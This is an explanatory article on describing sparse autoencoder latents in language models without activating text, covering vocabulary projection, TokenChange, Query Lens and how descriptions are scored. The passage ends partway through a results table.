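# Explaining sparse autoencoder latents from their decoder vectors and output effects, without activation examples

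## What is a dictionary latent, and why explain it without searching for text that activates it?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called latents, or "features" in many papers. One latent may be active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on errors in computer code, but training produces only numbers, so someone still has to work out what each latent stands for. Dictionaries can contain millions of latents, so researchers use other language models for most of this work.

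The usual way to explain a latent is to search a large body of text for passages that activate it, then have a language model summarise what those passages share. Some newer methods skip the search and work from the latent's own vector. This is possible because of how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, stores information as it runs.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

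A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

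After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays in it and contributes to the logits unless a later layer removes it. Adding a vector that points the same way as the unembedding's row for "war" therefore raises the score of "war". The vector also changes what the later layers compute, so the unembedding captures only part of its effect.

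### The sparse autoencoder and its two vectors

The residual stream is hard to read directly because its individual dimensions seldom have a clear meaning. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents each concept as a direction and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) started from this hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they trained sparse autoencoders on the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

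Write *x* for the residual stream vector at one token. The first equation gives the activation of latent *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the latent's encoder vector and *b<sub>i</sub>* is a learned offset. The dot product measures how far *x* points along the encoder vector, and the ReLU function turns any negative result into zero. For example, the latent is active with strength 3 if the expression in brackets equals 3, and inactive if it equals −2.

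The second equation rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The dictionary rebuilds *x* by multiplying each active latent's decoder vector *d<sub>i</sub>* by its activation, then adding the results and a fixed vector *b*<sup>dec</sup>. Training brings this sum close to *x* while penalising total activation, so most latents are zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The decomposition is useful but approximate, and it misses part of what the model computes.

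A latent's encoder vector determines what it detects, and its decoder vector determines what it writes. Training adjusts the two vectors separately, and they can point in different directions. "Writes" is shorthand, because the autoencoder is separate from the model, which runs without it. But researchers can actually write to the model's residual stream by adding a decoder vector to it while the model generates text, or by holding the latent at a chosen value. This is called steering, and it is one of the main reasons to describe latents, because a person who wants to push a model towards some topic or behaviour has to know which latent to use.

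### The standard pipeline

The usual way of describing latents goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Other researchers applied the method to sparse autoencoders, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls collecting activations over a large corpus the standard method. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version for dictionaries of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

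1. They run the model over a corpus, in this case 10 million tokens from the public RedPajama-v2 collection, cut into stretches of 256 tokens.
2. At every token they apply the autoencoder's encoder and record which latents are active and how strongly.
3. For each latent they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it is active. Many pipelines keep only the passages with the highest activations.
4. They show the passages to an explainer, the language model that writes the description. The active tokens stand between markers, with their strengths listed after each passage.
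5. They give the finished description to a scorer, also a language model, and test whether it can tell passages that activate the latent from passages that do not.

An earlier account of this pipeline by the research group EleutherAI gives an easy example, in which the marked words in three passages are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A reader can guess from these phrases that the latent responds to idioms.

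Harder cases depend a good deal on step 3. Paulo and colleagues found that using the passages that activate a latent most strongly produces concise, specific descriptions that miss its weaker activations. Descriptions based on passages drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths cover more, but they can become too broad to mean much. Many published descriptions come from simple versions of the pipeline that use only a few top passages. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, hosts many of these descriptions, and researchers often use them as reference labels when they test something new.

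### What the search costs and what it misses

Each latent is active in very few passages, less than 0.01% of the total according to Paulo and colleagues. At one passage in ten thousand, finding forty means going through 400,000 passages, or about 13 million tokens. One run over the corpus can collect passages for every latent in a dictionary, which reduces the computation per latent. But Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that each new sparse autoencoder requires repeating the whole process, from running the model to summarising the passages latent by latent. OpenAI had already listed heavy computation among the limitations of its method in 2023. The text that would best show what a latent responds to may also not be public, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

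The description also depends on which corpus the researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. These sentences suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets, one of which was a collection of books. Neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things more often than latents do, so this illusion may be weaker for latents.

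Whether a latent activates at all can depend on the corpus. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the latents in a layer never activated on their 10 million RedPajama tokens. The figure fell to 1% when they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data. Researchers call a latent "dead" if it never activates on the corpus they study, and some of these were evidently dead only on RedPajama. The choice of corpus seems to matter less for latents that do activate. Paulo and colleagues saw little difference in the quality of descriptions whether or not they searched the autoencoder's training data.

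More text would ease both problems but not a third, which is that activating text shows only when a latent is active, not how it affects the model's output. For example, OpenAI described a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the activating text would be the same in either case.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate the gap with a latent that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but promotes words about war. It promotes the idea of war in settings of commercial or social rivalry, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A summary of its activating passages would suggest a label like "competitive business text", and someone who steered a model using that label wouldn't expect the words about war. Someone who had seen only the promoted words would wrongly expect the latent to be active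 on battlefield reports.

Other latents activate on passages that show hardly any pattern. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a family of small open models, that was active on function words and punctuation. The explainer found no connection among them until it was given the tokens that the latent promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues report a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation and has no simple description in terms of its inputs. It is active where such words are likely to come next, so an explainer working from the inputs would have to approximate all of the model's computation up to that point. Its effect on the output can be described with a short list of related words. These two examples don't show how common such latents are.

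### Two ways to start from the decoder vector

The decoder vector is available as soon as training ends, and it is in the same space as the residual stream, so parts of the model can process it directly. One alternative to searching a corpus is to list the tokens that the latent promotes and have an explainer summarise the list. Vocabulary projection finds these tokens by multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding, while TokenChange holds the latent at a high value on ordinary prompts and records which logits change most. The other alternative is to insert the decoder vector into a prompt in place of a word and have the model say what the word means. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) calls this self-explanation.

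Later work on inserted vectors adds training. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) train a small adapter that transforms the vector before it enters an unchanged model. Meng and colleagues fine-tune the explainer, as does *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

Methods that start from the decoder vector alone don't use the encoder vector, which determines when a latent is active. Using their results to describe what a latent detects therefore assumes that what it writes is a good guide to what it detects. This is plausible for a latent about a famous bridge but only half true for the war latent.

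### How researchers score a description

EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier that should tell a reader whether the latent is active in a given passage. For a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it matches every activating passage but also many others. The description "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses every "won't". Commonly used scores differ in how well they detect low precision and low recall, and some test something else.

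The **simulation score** is the correlation between a latent's real activations and the activations a language model predicts for each token of a passage after reading the description. OpenAI introduced the score, and only a little over 1,000 of OpenAI's 307,200 neuron descriptions reached 0.8. Researchers usually compute it on passages where the latent is strongly active, so an overly broad description can still score well.

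The **detection score** measures how well a judge, given only the latent's description, can identify which passages in a mixture activate it. Papers report it as accuracy or as F1, which combines precision and recall. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and says whether the latent activates on those tokens.

The **generation score**, or hit rate, is the share of new texts, written by a language model to fit the description, that activate the latent. Pepper and colleagues note that it can disagree with detection. A broad label may help a judge recognise many activating passages without giving a model enough detail to write one, and texts written from a precise label may reliably activate the latent even though the label misses some of the contexts where it occurs.

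Gur-Arieh and colleagues use two scores. The **input score** is the share of descriptions for which sentences written to fit the description activate the latent more, on average, than sentences written not to fit it. The **output score** is the share for which a judge, given the description, can identify which of three sets of texts the model wrote while steered with that latent. The model wrote the other two sets while steered with other latents, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

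**Reference agreement** is the share of descriptions that a judge finds to match an existing label, usually one from Neuronpedia.

All of these depend on language models as judges or writers, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that a high simulation score may reflect the simulating model's skill as much as the description's quality. Human ratings offer some reassurance. Paulo and colleagues had people grade 81 descriptions against passages, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But the raters, too, were comparing descriptions with activating text. The reputation latent has a detection score of only 0.6, although its effect on the output is easy to describe.

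A description made without a corpus may still need one when the time comes to test it:

| Score | What the test uses | Activating text needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Corpus passages with recorded activations | Yes |
| Detection | Corpus passages, some activating and some not | Yes |
| Generation | New texts written to fit the description | No |
| Input | New sentences written to fit, or not to fit, the description | No |
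| Output | Texts the model writes while steered | No |
| Reference agreement | An existing label | Indirectly, if the label came from activating text |

Detection and simulation scores are not meaningful for a latent on a corpus where it is dead, because there are no activating passages to show the judge. Generation and output scores are still possible.

Reference agreement needs the most care because its dependence on activating text is easy to overlook. The test compares only two short descriptions, but one of them, the Neuronpedia label, is a summary of activating passages. Meng and colleagues, who rely on this score, say that it does not establish whether a description is correct. If the label for the war latent were "competitive business text" and a new method produced "war", a judge would probably record a mismatch, even though each description would be right about one side of the latent.

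## How can a latent be described from the tokens it promotes?

Multiplying a latent's decoder vector by the model's unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and an explainer summarises the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. For example, the latent for competitive business text promotes the word "war", which anyone with the weights can find this way without collecting any passages.

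### Vocabulary projection

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who call this method VocabProj, write the scores of latent *i* as:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Here *W<sub>U</sub>* is the unembedding and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the decoder vector. LayerNorm, which the model applies to the residual stream just before the unembedding, rescales a vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Each entry of *w* is the dot product of the rescaled decoder vector with one token's row of the unembedding. Researchers say the latent promotes the tokens at the top of the ranking, whose logits it raises, and suppresses those at the bottom, whose logits it lowers.

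Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of five tokens, and a latent's decoder vector is (2, −1, −1). The example leaves out LayerNorm. If LayerNorm's learned weights are all equal, it would only divide every score here by the same number.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Score | Contribution at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | (2, 0, −1) | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 15 |
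| battle | (1, −1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 9 |
| market | (1, 1, 0) | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 |
| the | (0, 1, −1) | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| gentle | (−1, 1, 1) | −2 − 1 − 1 = −4 | −12 |

This latent promotes "war" and "battle", suppresses "gentle" and hardly affects the other two tokens. The last column shows why the calculation doesn't require the latent's activation. At activation 3, the latent writes three times its decoder vector, which triples every score and leaves the order unchanged. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the activation only rescales the logits, so the decoder vector alone determines the ranking. LayerNorm doesn't change the ranking either. In a running model, it divides the whole residual stream by a number that depends on everything else in the stream but is the same for all tokens.

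The effect grows steeply with the latent's activation, because the model exponentiates logits to get probabilities. At activation 1, the latent adds 2 more to the logit of "war" than to that of "battle", which makes "war" about 7 times as likely relative to "battle" as it was before. At activation 3, the gap is 6 and the factor is about 400.

A latent can also promote a token without making it the model's top prediction. If the rest of the residual stream gives "market" a logit of 8 and "war" a logit of 1, the latent raises them to 9 and 6 at activation 1, so "market" stays ahead. At activation 3 it raises them to 11 and 16, which puts "war" ahead.

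Other vectors and matrices would fit the same formula. The encoder vector has the right dimensions, and so does the embedding, the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four combinations on small samples and compared their input scores, which measure how well a description fits the text that activates the latent. For 64 latents of Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder vector scored 27% with the unembedding and the encoder vector scored 14%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it is still a little surprising because one might expect the encoder vector to do better on a test of what activates a latent. In larger samples, the unembedding did slightly better than the embedding, and the decoder vector with the unembedding became the standard version.

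### From the logit lens to latents

The idea comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who multiplied GPT-2's residual stream at intermediate layers by the unembedding, as though the model had stopped there. The results often made sense as early guesses at the next token. Partway through a sentence that begins "We train GPT-3, an", for example, the guesses included "enormous" and "massive". nostalgebraist named the technique the logit lens and warned that it reveals only some of the information in the activations.

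A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and applying the unembedding to its intermediate vectors would then produce nonsense. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Directions therefore tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer, though this doesn't hold for every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. A survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), still lists the assumption of a shared space as the main limitation of vocabulary projection.

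The next step was to apply the unembedding to a model's weights, which requires no input text. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each feed-forward layer as a memory made of keys and values. The layer compares the residual stream with each key, and the strength of the match determines how much of the corresponding value vector it adds to the stream. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, with encoder vectors as keys and decoder vectors as values.

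Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output embedding and checked whether the top token was the word that followed the passage that most strongly triggered the matching key. In the upper layers of a 16-layer model, the two matched in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary.

A follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), tested longer lists by asking graduate students to look for patterns among the top 30 tokens of each value vector. One list contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another consisted of relative pronouns such as "which", "whose" and "whom". The students found far fewer patterns in the combined output of a whole layer, which mixes many value vectors. Sparse autoencoders are designed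 to separate such mixtures, so this is a good reason to expect projection to work on latents.

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied the method to sparse autoencoder latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and looked at the scores of the entire vocabulary as well as the top few tokens. For most latents, the scores form a rough bell curve with some outliers, and the positive outliers are often related words. For example, one latent promotes words related to statistics. For other latents, the scores form two humps that divide much of the vocabulary by its form. Latent 4467 promotes tokens that don't begin with a space, which is hard to tell from a short list of examples.

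A short list can also make a latent look narrower than it is. Latent 89 promotes tokens in capitals generally, but its top ten tokens are pairs of capital letters after a space, which suggests a latent for two-letter abbreviations. Bloom and Lin found the broader pattern in the full distribution, using a statistical test borrowed from biology. The test checks whether the members of a prepared set, such as verbs ending in "-ing" or common girls' names, rank higher than other tokens. It uses the whole ranking, but it can only find sets prepared in advance.

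### TokenChange

Projection leaves out how later layers respond to the altered residual stream. TokenChange includes their response by measuring the latent's total effect on the logits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. They draw 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile.
2. They run the model on these prompts and record every token's logit at every position.
3. They run it again with the latent held at a high value, and record the logits again.
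4. For each token in the vocabulary, they subtract the first logit from the second and average the difference over all 1,024 positions.
5. They pass the 20 tokens at the top and the 20 at the bottom to the explainer. For vocabulary projection they use the top and bottom 50.

The prompts are ordinary text and needn't activate the latent, so this involves no search.

The toy model shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose a later layer responds to the latent by adding (−1, 3, 1) to the residual stream. The total change is then (1, 2, 0), and the same dot products give "market" a score of 3, "war" and "the" 2 each, "gentle" 1 and "battle" −1. Projection would still rank "war" first because it uses only the original vector, while TokenChange would rank "market" first, which is the token the model would actually promote most.

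This gain in realism makes the result depend on the prompts and on the value at which the latent is held. Later layers respond differently in different contexts, so an average over random text may dilute an effect that appears only in some contexts. If the war latent promotes "war" mainly after words like "trade" or "bidding", few random prompts will show the effect at full strength.

The value at which the latent is held matters because the later layers' response isn't proportional to the activation. Lee and colleagues explain this with a graph of one token's logit against the latent's activation. If only the direct path existed, the graph would be a straight line, with a slope given by projection. The actual graph is a curve, and TokenChange measures the difference in height between two points on it, so moving the second point can change which tokens rank highest.

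They also measured how much the held value matters. They took the 25 tokens that steering moved furthest up the model's next-token ranking and calculated what percentage were also in TokenChange's top 25. For latents of Gemma 3 270M, raising the held value from 1 to 10 increased the overlap from 5.9% to 9.7%. For GPT-2 small, the same change reduced it slightly, from 13.6% to 12.7%. No single value was best for every model, and very high values push a model out of its normal range. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered strongly with a latent for purchasing activities, some of the text degenerated into repeating the word "purchase".

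Researchers can also account for the later layers without choosing a value at which to hold the latent. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a very small change to one layer's residual stream shifts the final residual stream, at the same position and at later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts produces one matrix per layer. Multiplying a vector by that matrix, then applying the usual normalisation and unembedding, gives a ranked list of tokens. The lens was designed for activations, but decoder vectors are in the same space, so they could be multiplied by the same matrix. The lens averages over contexts, as TokenChange does, but it uses a linear approximation, so it can miss effects that appear only when the latent is strongly active. Query Lens uses a similar calculation and is designed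 for latents.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that the simpler methods, projection and TokenChange, tend to produce similar descriptions, so they left TokenChange out of one manual comparison.

### From a token list to a description

Both methods produce a list of tokens, which an explainer has to turn into a sentence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. They told it that the tokens were related to a vector and asked for the vector's most likely meaning or function, in one specific sentence about the theme that the most relevant tokens share. They also warned it that the list may contain noise such as symbols and programming jargon. This works well when the list has little noise. For example, the top tokens of one latent in layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B all concern games and players, and its description is "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics".

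Under its instructions, the explainer must ignore differences in language between tokens. This makes sense for a latent that promotes "bank" in six languages, but it could hide the pattern in a latent that promotes French words whatever their meaning. The explainer must also look for a shared theme, even if none exists. People given a similar task found patterns even in noise. In the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues, the students linked 37% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to some concept, but also 16% of the top tokens of random vectors. A language model told to find a theme is likely to make the same mistake, and its explanation will sound as confident as a correct one.

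Gur-Arieh and colleagues list sensitivity to the prompt as a limitation of their methods. They tried several other prompts for vocabulary projection, including some with worked examples for each model, and saw no significant improvement, so better wording may not help much when the token list is poor.

Many token lists are hard to interpret because tokens are often pieces of words. For one GPT-2 small latent, Lee and colleagues report a projection that includes "resil", "stru", "ried", "gie", a row of angle brackets, "biologist" and "ecology". Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "zoo" for the same latent, so "biologist" and "ecology" were the useful clues, but an explainer with only the first list has little reason to trust them over the other tokens. Whole words can be difficult too. The graduate students needed an average of 8.5 minutes per vector because the tokens came without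 context and many were rare or had several meanings. Some patterns, such as a list of European villages near rivers, also required outside knowledge to recognize.

The explainer may also include noise or add details that aren't in the tokens. For a Gemma 2 2B latent that promotes words like "weeks" and "weekends", the TokenChange description also includes "programming or markup elements", which are probably the kind of noise the explainer is warned about in the prompt. The projection description adds that the latent probably concerns scheduling or planning, which is a guess about why those words belong together. For another latent, the TokenChange description centres on the word "general", while the projection description includes self-reflection, identity and themes in literature or philosophy. The plainer TokenChange description is easier to check and probably closer to the tokens.

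Another problem is that the researchers gave the explainer the promoted and suppressed tokens together and, for simplicity, didn't ask it to distinguish them. Bloom and Lin found that the two ends of the ranking rarely both make sense, so for many latents, half of the 100 tokens from projection are likely to be noise.

Mixing promoted and suppressed tokens in one list can be worse when both sets make sense. Bloom and Lin describe a latent that promotes "Mr" and men's names and suppresses words associated with women. An explainer given the mixed list could reasonably answer "gender", but someone steering the model with that latent wouldn't know from this answer which way the text would shift. Two labelled lists would avoid this with almost no extra work.

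## Which latents have a readable list of promoted tokens?

Vocabulary projection produces a token list for every latent, but many of the lists are jumbled. Readable lists are most common in a model's last layers and, in some models, are also common in the first. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the readable lists by applying fixed tests to every latent's list, a method that needs no text or explainer. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models passed, but that share depends heavily on the pass mark.

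### Three tests of a list

For each latent, Liu and Deng make an output list of tokens by vocabulary projection and an input list by multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix. Tokens at the top of the input list have embeddings that point along the encoder vector, so they should activate the latent, at least in early layers, where the residual stream still resembles the token's embedding.

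They considered 23 measures of how well a list hangs together and kept three that were only moderately correlated:

- Spelling similarity compares every pair among the top ten tokens. It divides the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from 1. "War" and "wars" score 0.75, while "war" and "battle" score 0.17.
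- Embedding similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens. It is high when the model represents the tokens in similar ways, even if their spellings differ.
- Entropy shows how evenly probability spreads over the top 100 tokens after a softmax turns their scores into probabilities. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 4.6 when all 100 have equal shares, so a low value is better.

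A latent has to pass all three tests. In layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one passing latent promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "chilled" and "frozen", and another promotes "your" in several languages. A third promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC", which share letters but no obvious meaning, so a list can pass without helping an explainer much. Latents that promote related but different words, such as "coffee", "tea" and "soda", are less likely to pass the spelling test.

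None of the measures has a natural cutoff. Liu and Deng used each measure's median in one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, as the cutoff for every layer. By construction, half of the latents in that layer pass each test, so at most half pass all three. Averaged over layers, 24% of output lists passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The average rises to about 50% in both models if the cutoffs are loosened so that three-quarters of the chosen layer passes each test, and falls to 10% if they are tightened so that only a quarter does.

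The figure of a quarter therefore doesn't establish how many latents have readable lists. The pattern over depth hardly changed as the cutoffs moved, so layers of the same model can be compared more safely than different models, which each have their own cutoffs. The entropy limit is 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B, which is too strict to allow an even split between two tokens, and 2.91 for Llama 3.1 8B, which would allow an even split among 18.

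### Depth and tied embeddings

In both Gemma models, the share of latents with a readable output list is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The share with a readable input list follows a similar U-shape.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, almost no latents in the early layers have a readable output list, but the share rises steadily with depth and passes 50% in the last layer. Readable input lists are common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of latents have a readable list of either kind.

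Liu and Deng attribute the difference to tied embeddings, where a model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. Gemma 2 does this and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't. Suppose an early latent detects the token "war". The residual stream that the autoencoder reconstructs still consists largely of that token's input vector, so the latent's decoder vector is likely to point in roughly the same direction. In Gemma, the unembedding row for "war" points that way too, which puts "war" at the top of the output list. In Llama, that row is a different vector, so the output list can be incoherent even though the input list is clear.

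A readable output list from an early Gemma layer may therefore reflect what the latent detects more than what it makes the model say. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied single-token latents, which are active almost entirely on one word and its variants. For 89% of these, the top token in the vocabulary projection was the word that activates the latent most, compared with 12% for other latents. Single-token latents are rare, though. GPT-2 small had 364 among nearly 295,000 latents, and 91% of those 364 were in the first layer. For most latents, the top promoted token is a poor guide to the exact word that activates them, though it may be related to that word.

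A latent with no readable list can still affect the model's computation. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between token positions, compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from that position and earlier ones. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the matrices that produce the next layer's queries and keys, and simulated how much attention each latent would direct to every other. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents directed at least 95% of their attention to ten latents in at least one attention head. When they removed one of these latents from the running model, that head's attention nearly always changed more than when they removed a comparison latent.

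In most Gemma layers, latents without a readable list also tended to play a larger role in attention than latents with one. Some of the jumbled lists in the middle layers may therefore belong to latents that direct attention instead of promoting particular tokens.

### Do the lists match real effects?

Liu and Deng checked their tests against the judgement of Llama 3 70B. For each of eight layers per model, they gave it the top five tokens of 1,000 latents that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three, and asked whether each latent's tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the tests at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample made agreement easier because it left out latents that passed only one or two tests, which are the hardest to classify.

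They then tested whether a coherent list corresponds to an effect on the output. Unlike the lists, this check needs activating text:

1. They picked 100 passing latents in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. For each latent, they took the passage that activates it most and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks.
3. They removed the latent at that token and measured how far the logit of its top listed token moved.
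4. They did the same with a comparison latent that had failed all three tests, was active at the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length.

The passing latent moved the logit further than the comparison latent in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing latents and at most about 0.13 for comparison latents.

This is good evidence that the lists identify tokens that the latents affect, but the comparison favours the passing latents. The logit is for a token on the passing latent's list, and the passage is the one where that latent is most active. The comparison latent was matched on decoder vector length but not on activation, so it may have been writing much less to the residual stream. Liu and Deng also report the size of each change but not its direction, so the result doesn't show that the latents promoted the tokens.

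Cho and colleagues did measure the direction of the effect, and they averaged over all positions where a latent was active instead of choosing the strongest. For single-token latents in Gemma 2 2B's Gemma Scope dictionaries, removing the latent lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.26 in the last quarter of the layers and by only 0.02 in the first quarter. Removing an early latent mainly disrupted later layers, while removing a late one changed the output directly. Vocabulary projection should therefore suit late latents better, because it ignores the computation between the latent and the output.

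### Effects that pass through later layers

A latent's direct effect is what its decoder vector contributes to the logits through the unembedding. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, whose outputs change because the latent has changed the residual stream. Query Lens (Lee et al., ICML 2026) estimates both effects together.

Each layer contains two blocks, one for attention and one feed-forward, which add their outputs to the residual stream *h*. If *h* changes by a small amount *δ*, a block's output changes by about *Jδ*, where *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. After the block, the stream has therefore changed by *δ* + *Jδ*, or (*I* + *J*)*δ*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Starting with the decoder vector and repeating this for all *n* later blocks gives a score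 for every token:

$$s = W_U\,(I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,d_i$$

As before, *W<sub>U</sub>* is the unembedding and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the decoder vector. The formula leaves out LayerNorm. With only two later blocks, the product in the middle expands to four terms:

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

Each term is a route from the latent to the output. The identity is the direct route, *J*<sub>1</sub> and *J*<sub>2</sub> each go through one block, and *J*<sub>2</sub>*J*<sub>1</sub> goes through both. If we keep only the identity, we get *W<sub>U</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*, which is the logit lens.

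In the earlier toy model, the later layer's response corresponds to *Jd* if it is proportional to the latent's activation. The top token is then "war" with the identity alone, as with projection, and "market" with the full product, as with TokenChange.

With ten layers remaining, the product has 20 factors and expands to more than a million terms. Software can apply the product without calculating each term by carrying a single vector through the blocks in order, which takes about as much compute as one ordinary pass through those layers.

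Query Lens also propagates the encoder vector back through the blocks before the latent to the model's input. Comparing the result with the token embeddings shows which replacement for the current token would raise the latent's activation most. Liu and Deng's input list leaves out the earlier blocks, so it keeps only the identity on the input side too.

The Jacobians depend on the model's input, so Query Lens needs some reference text. Lee and colleagues used 1,024 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile, about 33,000 tokens. As with TokenChange, this involves no corpus search. The choice of passages made little difference for GPT-2 small. When they made decoder lists from three separate samples, an average of 89% of the tokens on at least one list were on all three.

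Anthropic's Jacobian lens follows the same principle, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is again the special case in which the Jacobian lens's matrix is the identity. Researchers have begun to apply the Jacobian lens to directions as well as activations. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to rank the tokens associated with a direction. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the lens's results in early layers as noisy and hard to interpret.

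### How much Query Lens improves the lists

Lee and colleagues tested the top 25 tokens from each method with an input score and an output score. Both measure overlap between sets of tokens, unlike Gur-Arieh and colleagues' scores of the same names. For the input score, they took at least 20 sentences that activate the latent, found the most strongly activating token in each, and calculated the share of these tokens that the method had listed. The output score is the measure described earlier for TokenChange, which compares a method's list with the 25 tokens that steering moves furthest up the ranking.

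Each cell below gives input overlap and then output overlap, in per cent:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of encoder vector | 7.8 / 4.3 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 1.7 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 4.4 |
| Projection of decoder vector | 11.7 / 12.6 | 2.1 / 6.1 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 8.3 |
| TokenChange, latent held at 10 | 31.4 / 12.7 | 10.1 / 9.7 | 9.3 / 8.4 | 14.2 / 8.9 |
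| Query Lens, encoder vector | 39.3 / 2.0 | 21.8 / 1.4 | 14.1 / 1.5 | 21.7 / 0.6 |
| Query Lens, decoder vector | 26.4 / 15.2 | 10.3 / 10.6 | 8.6 / 9.3 | 11.7 / 9.4 |

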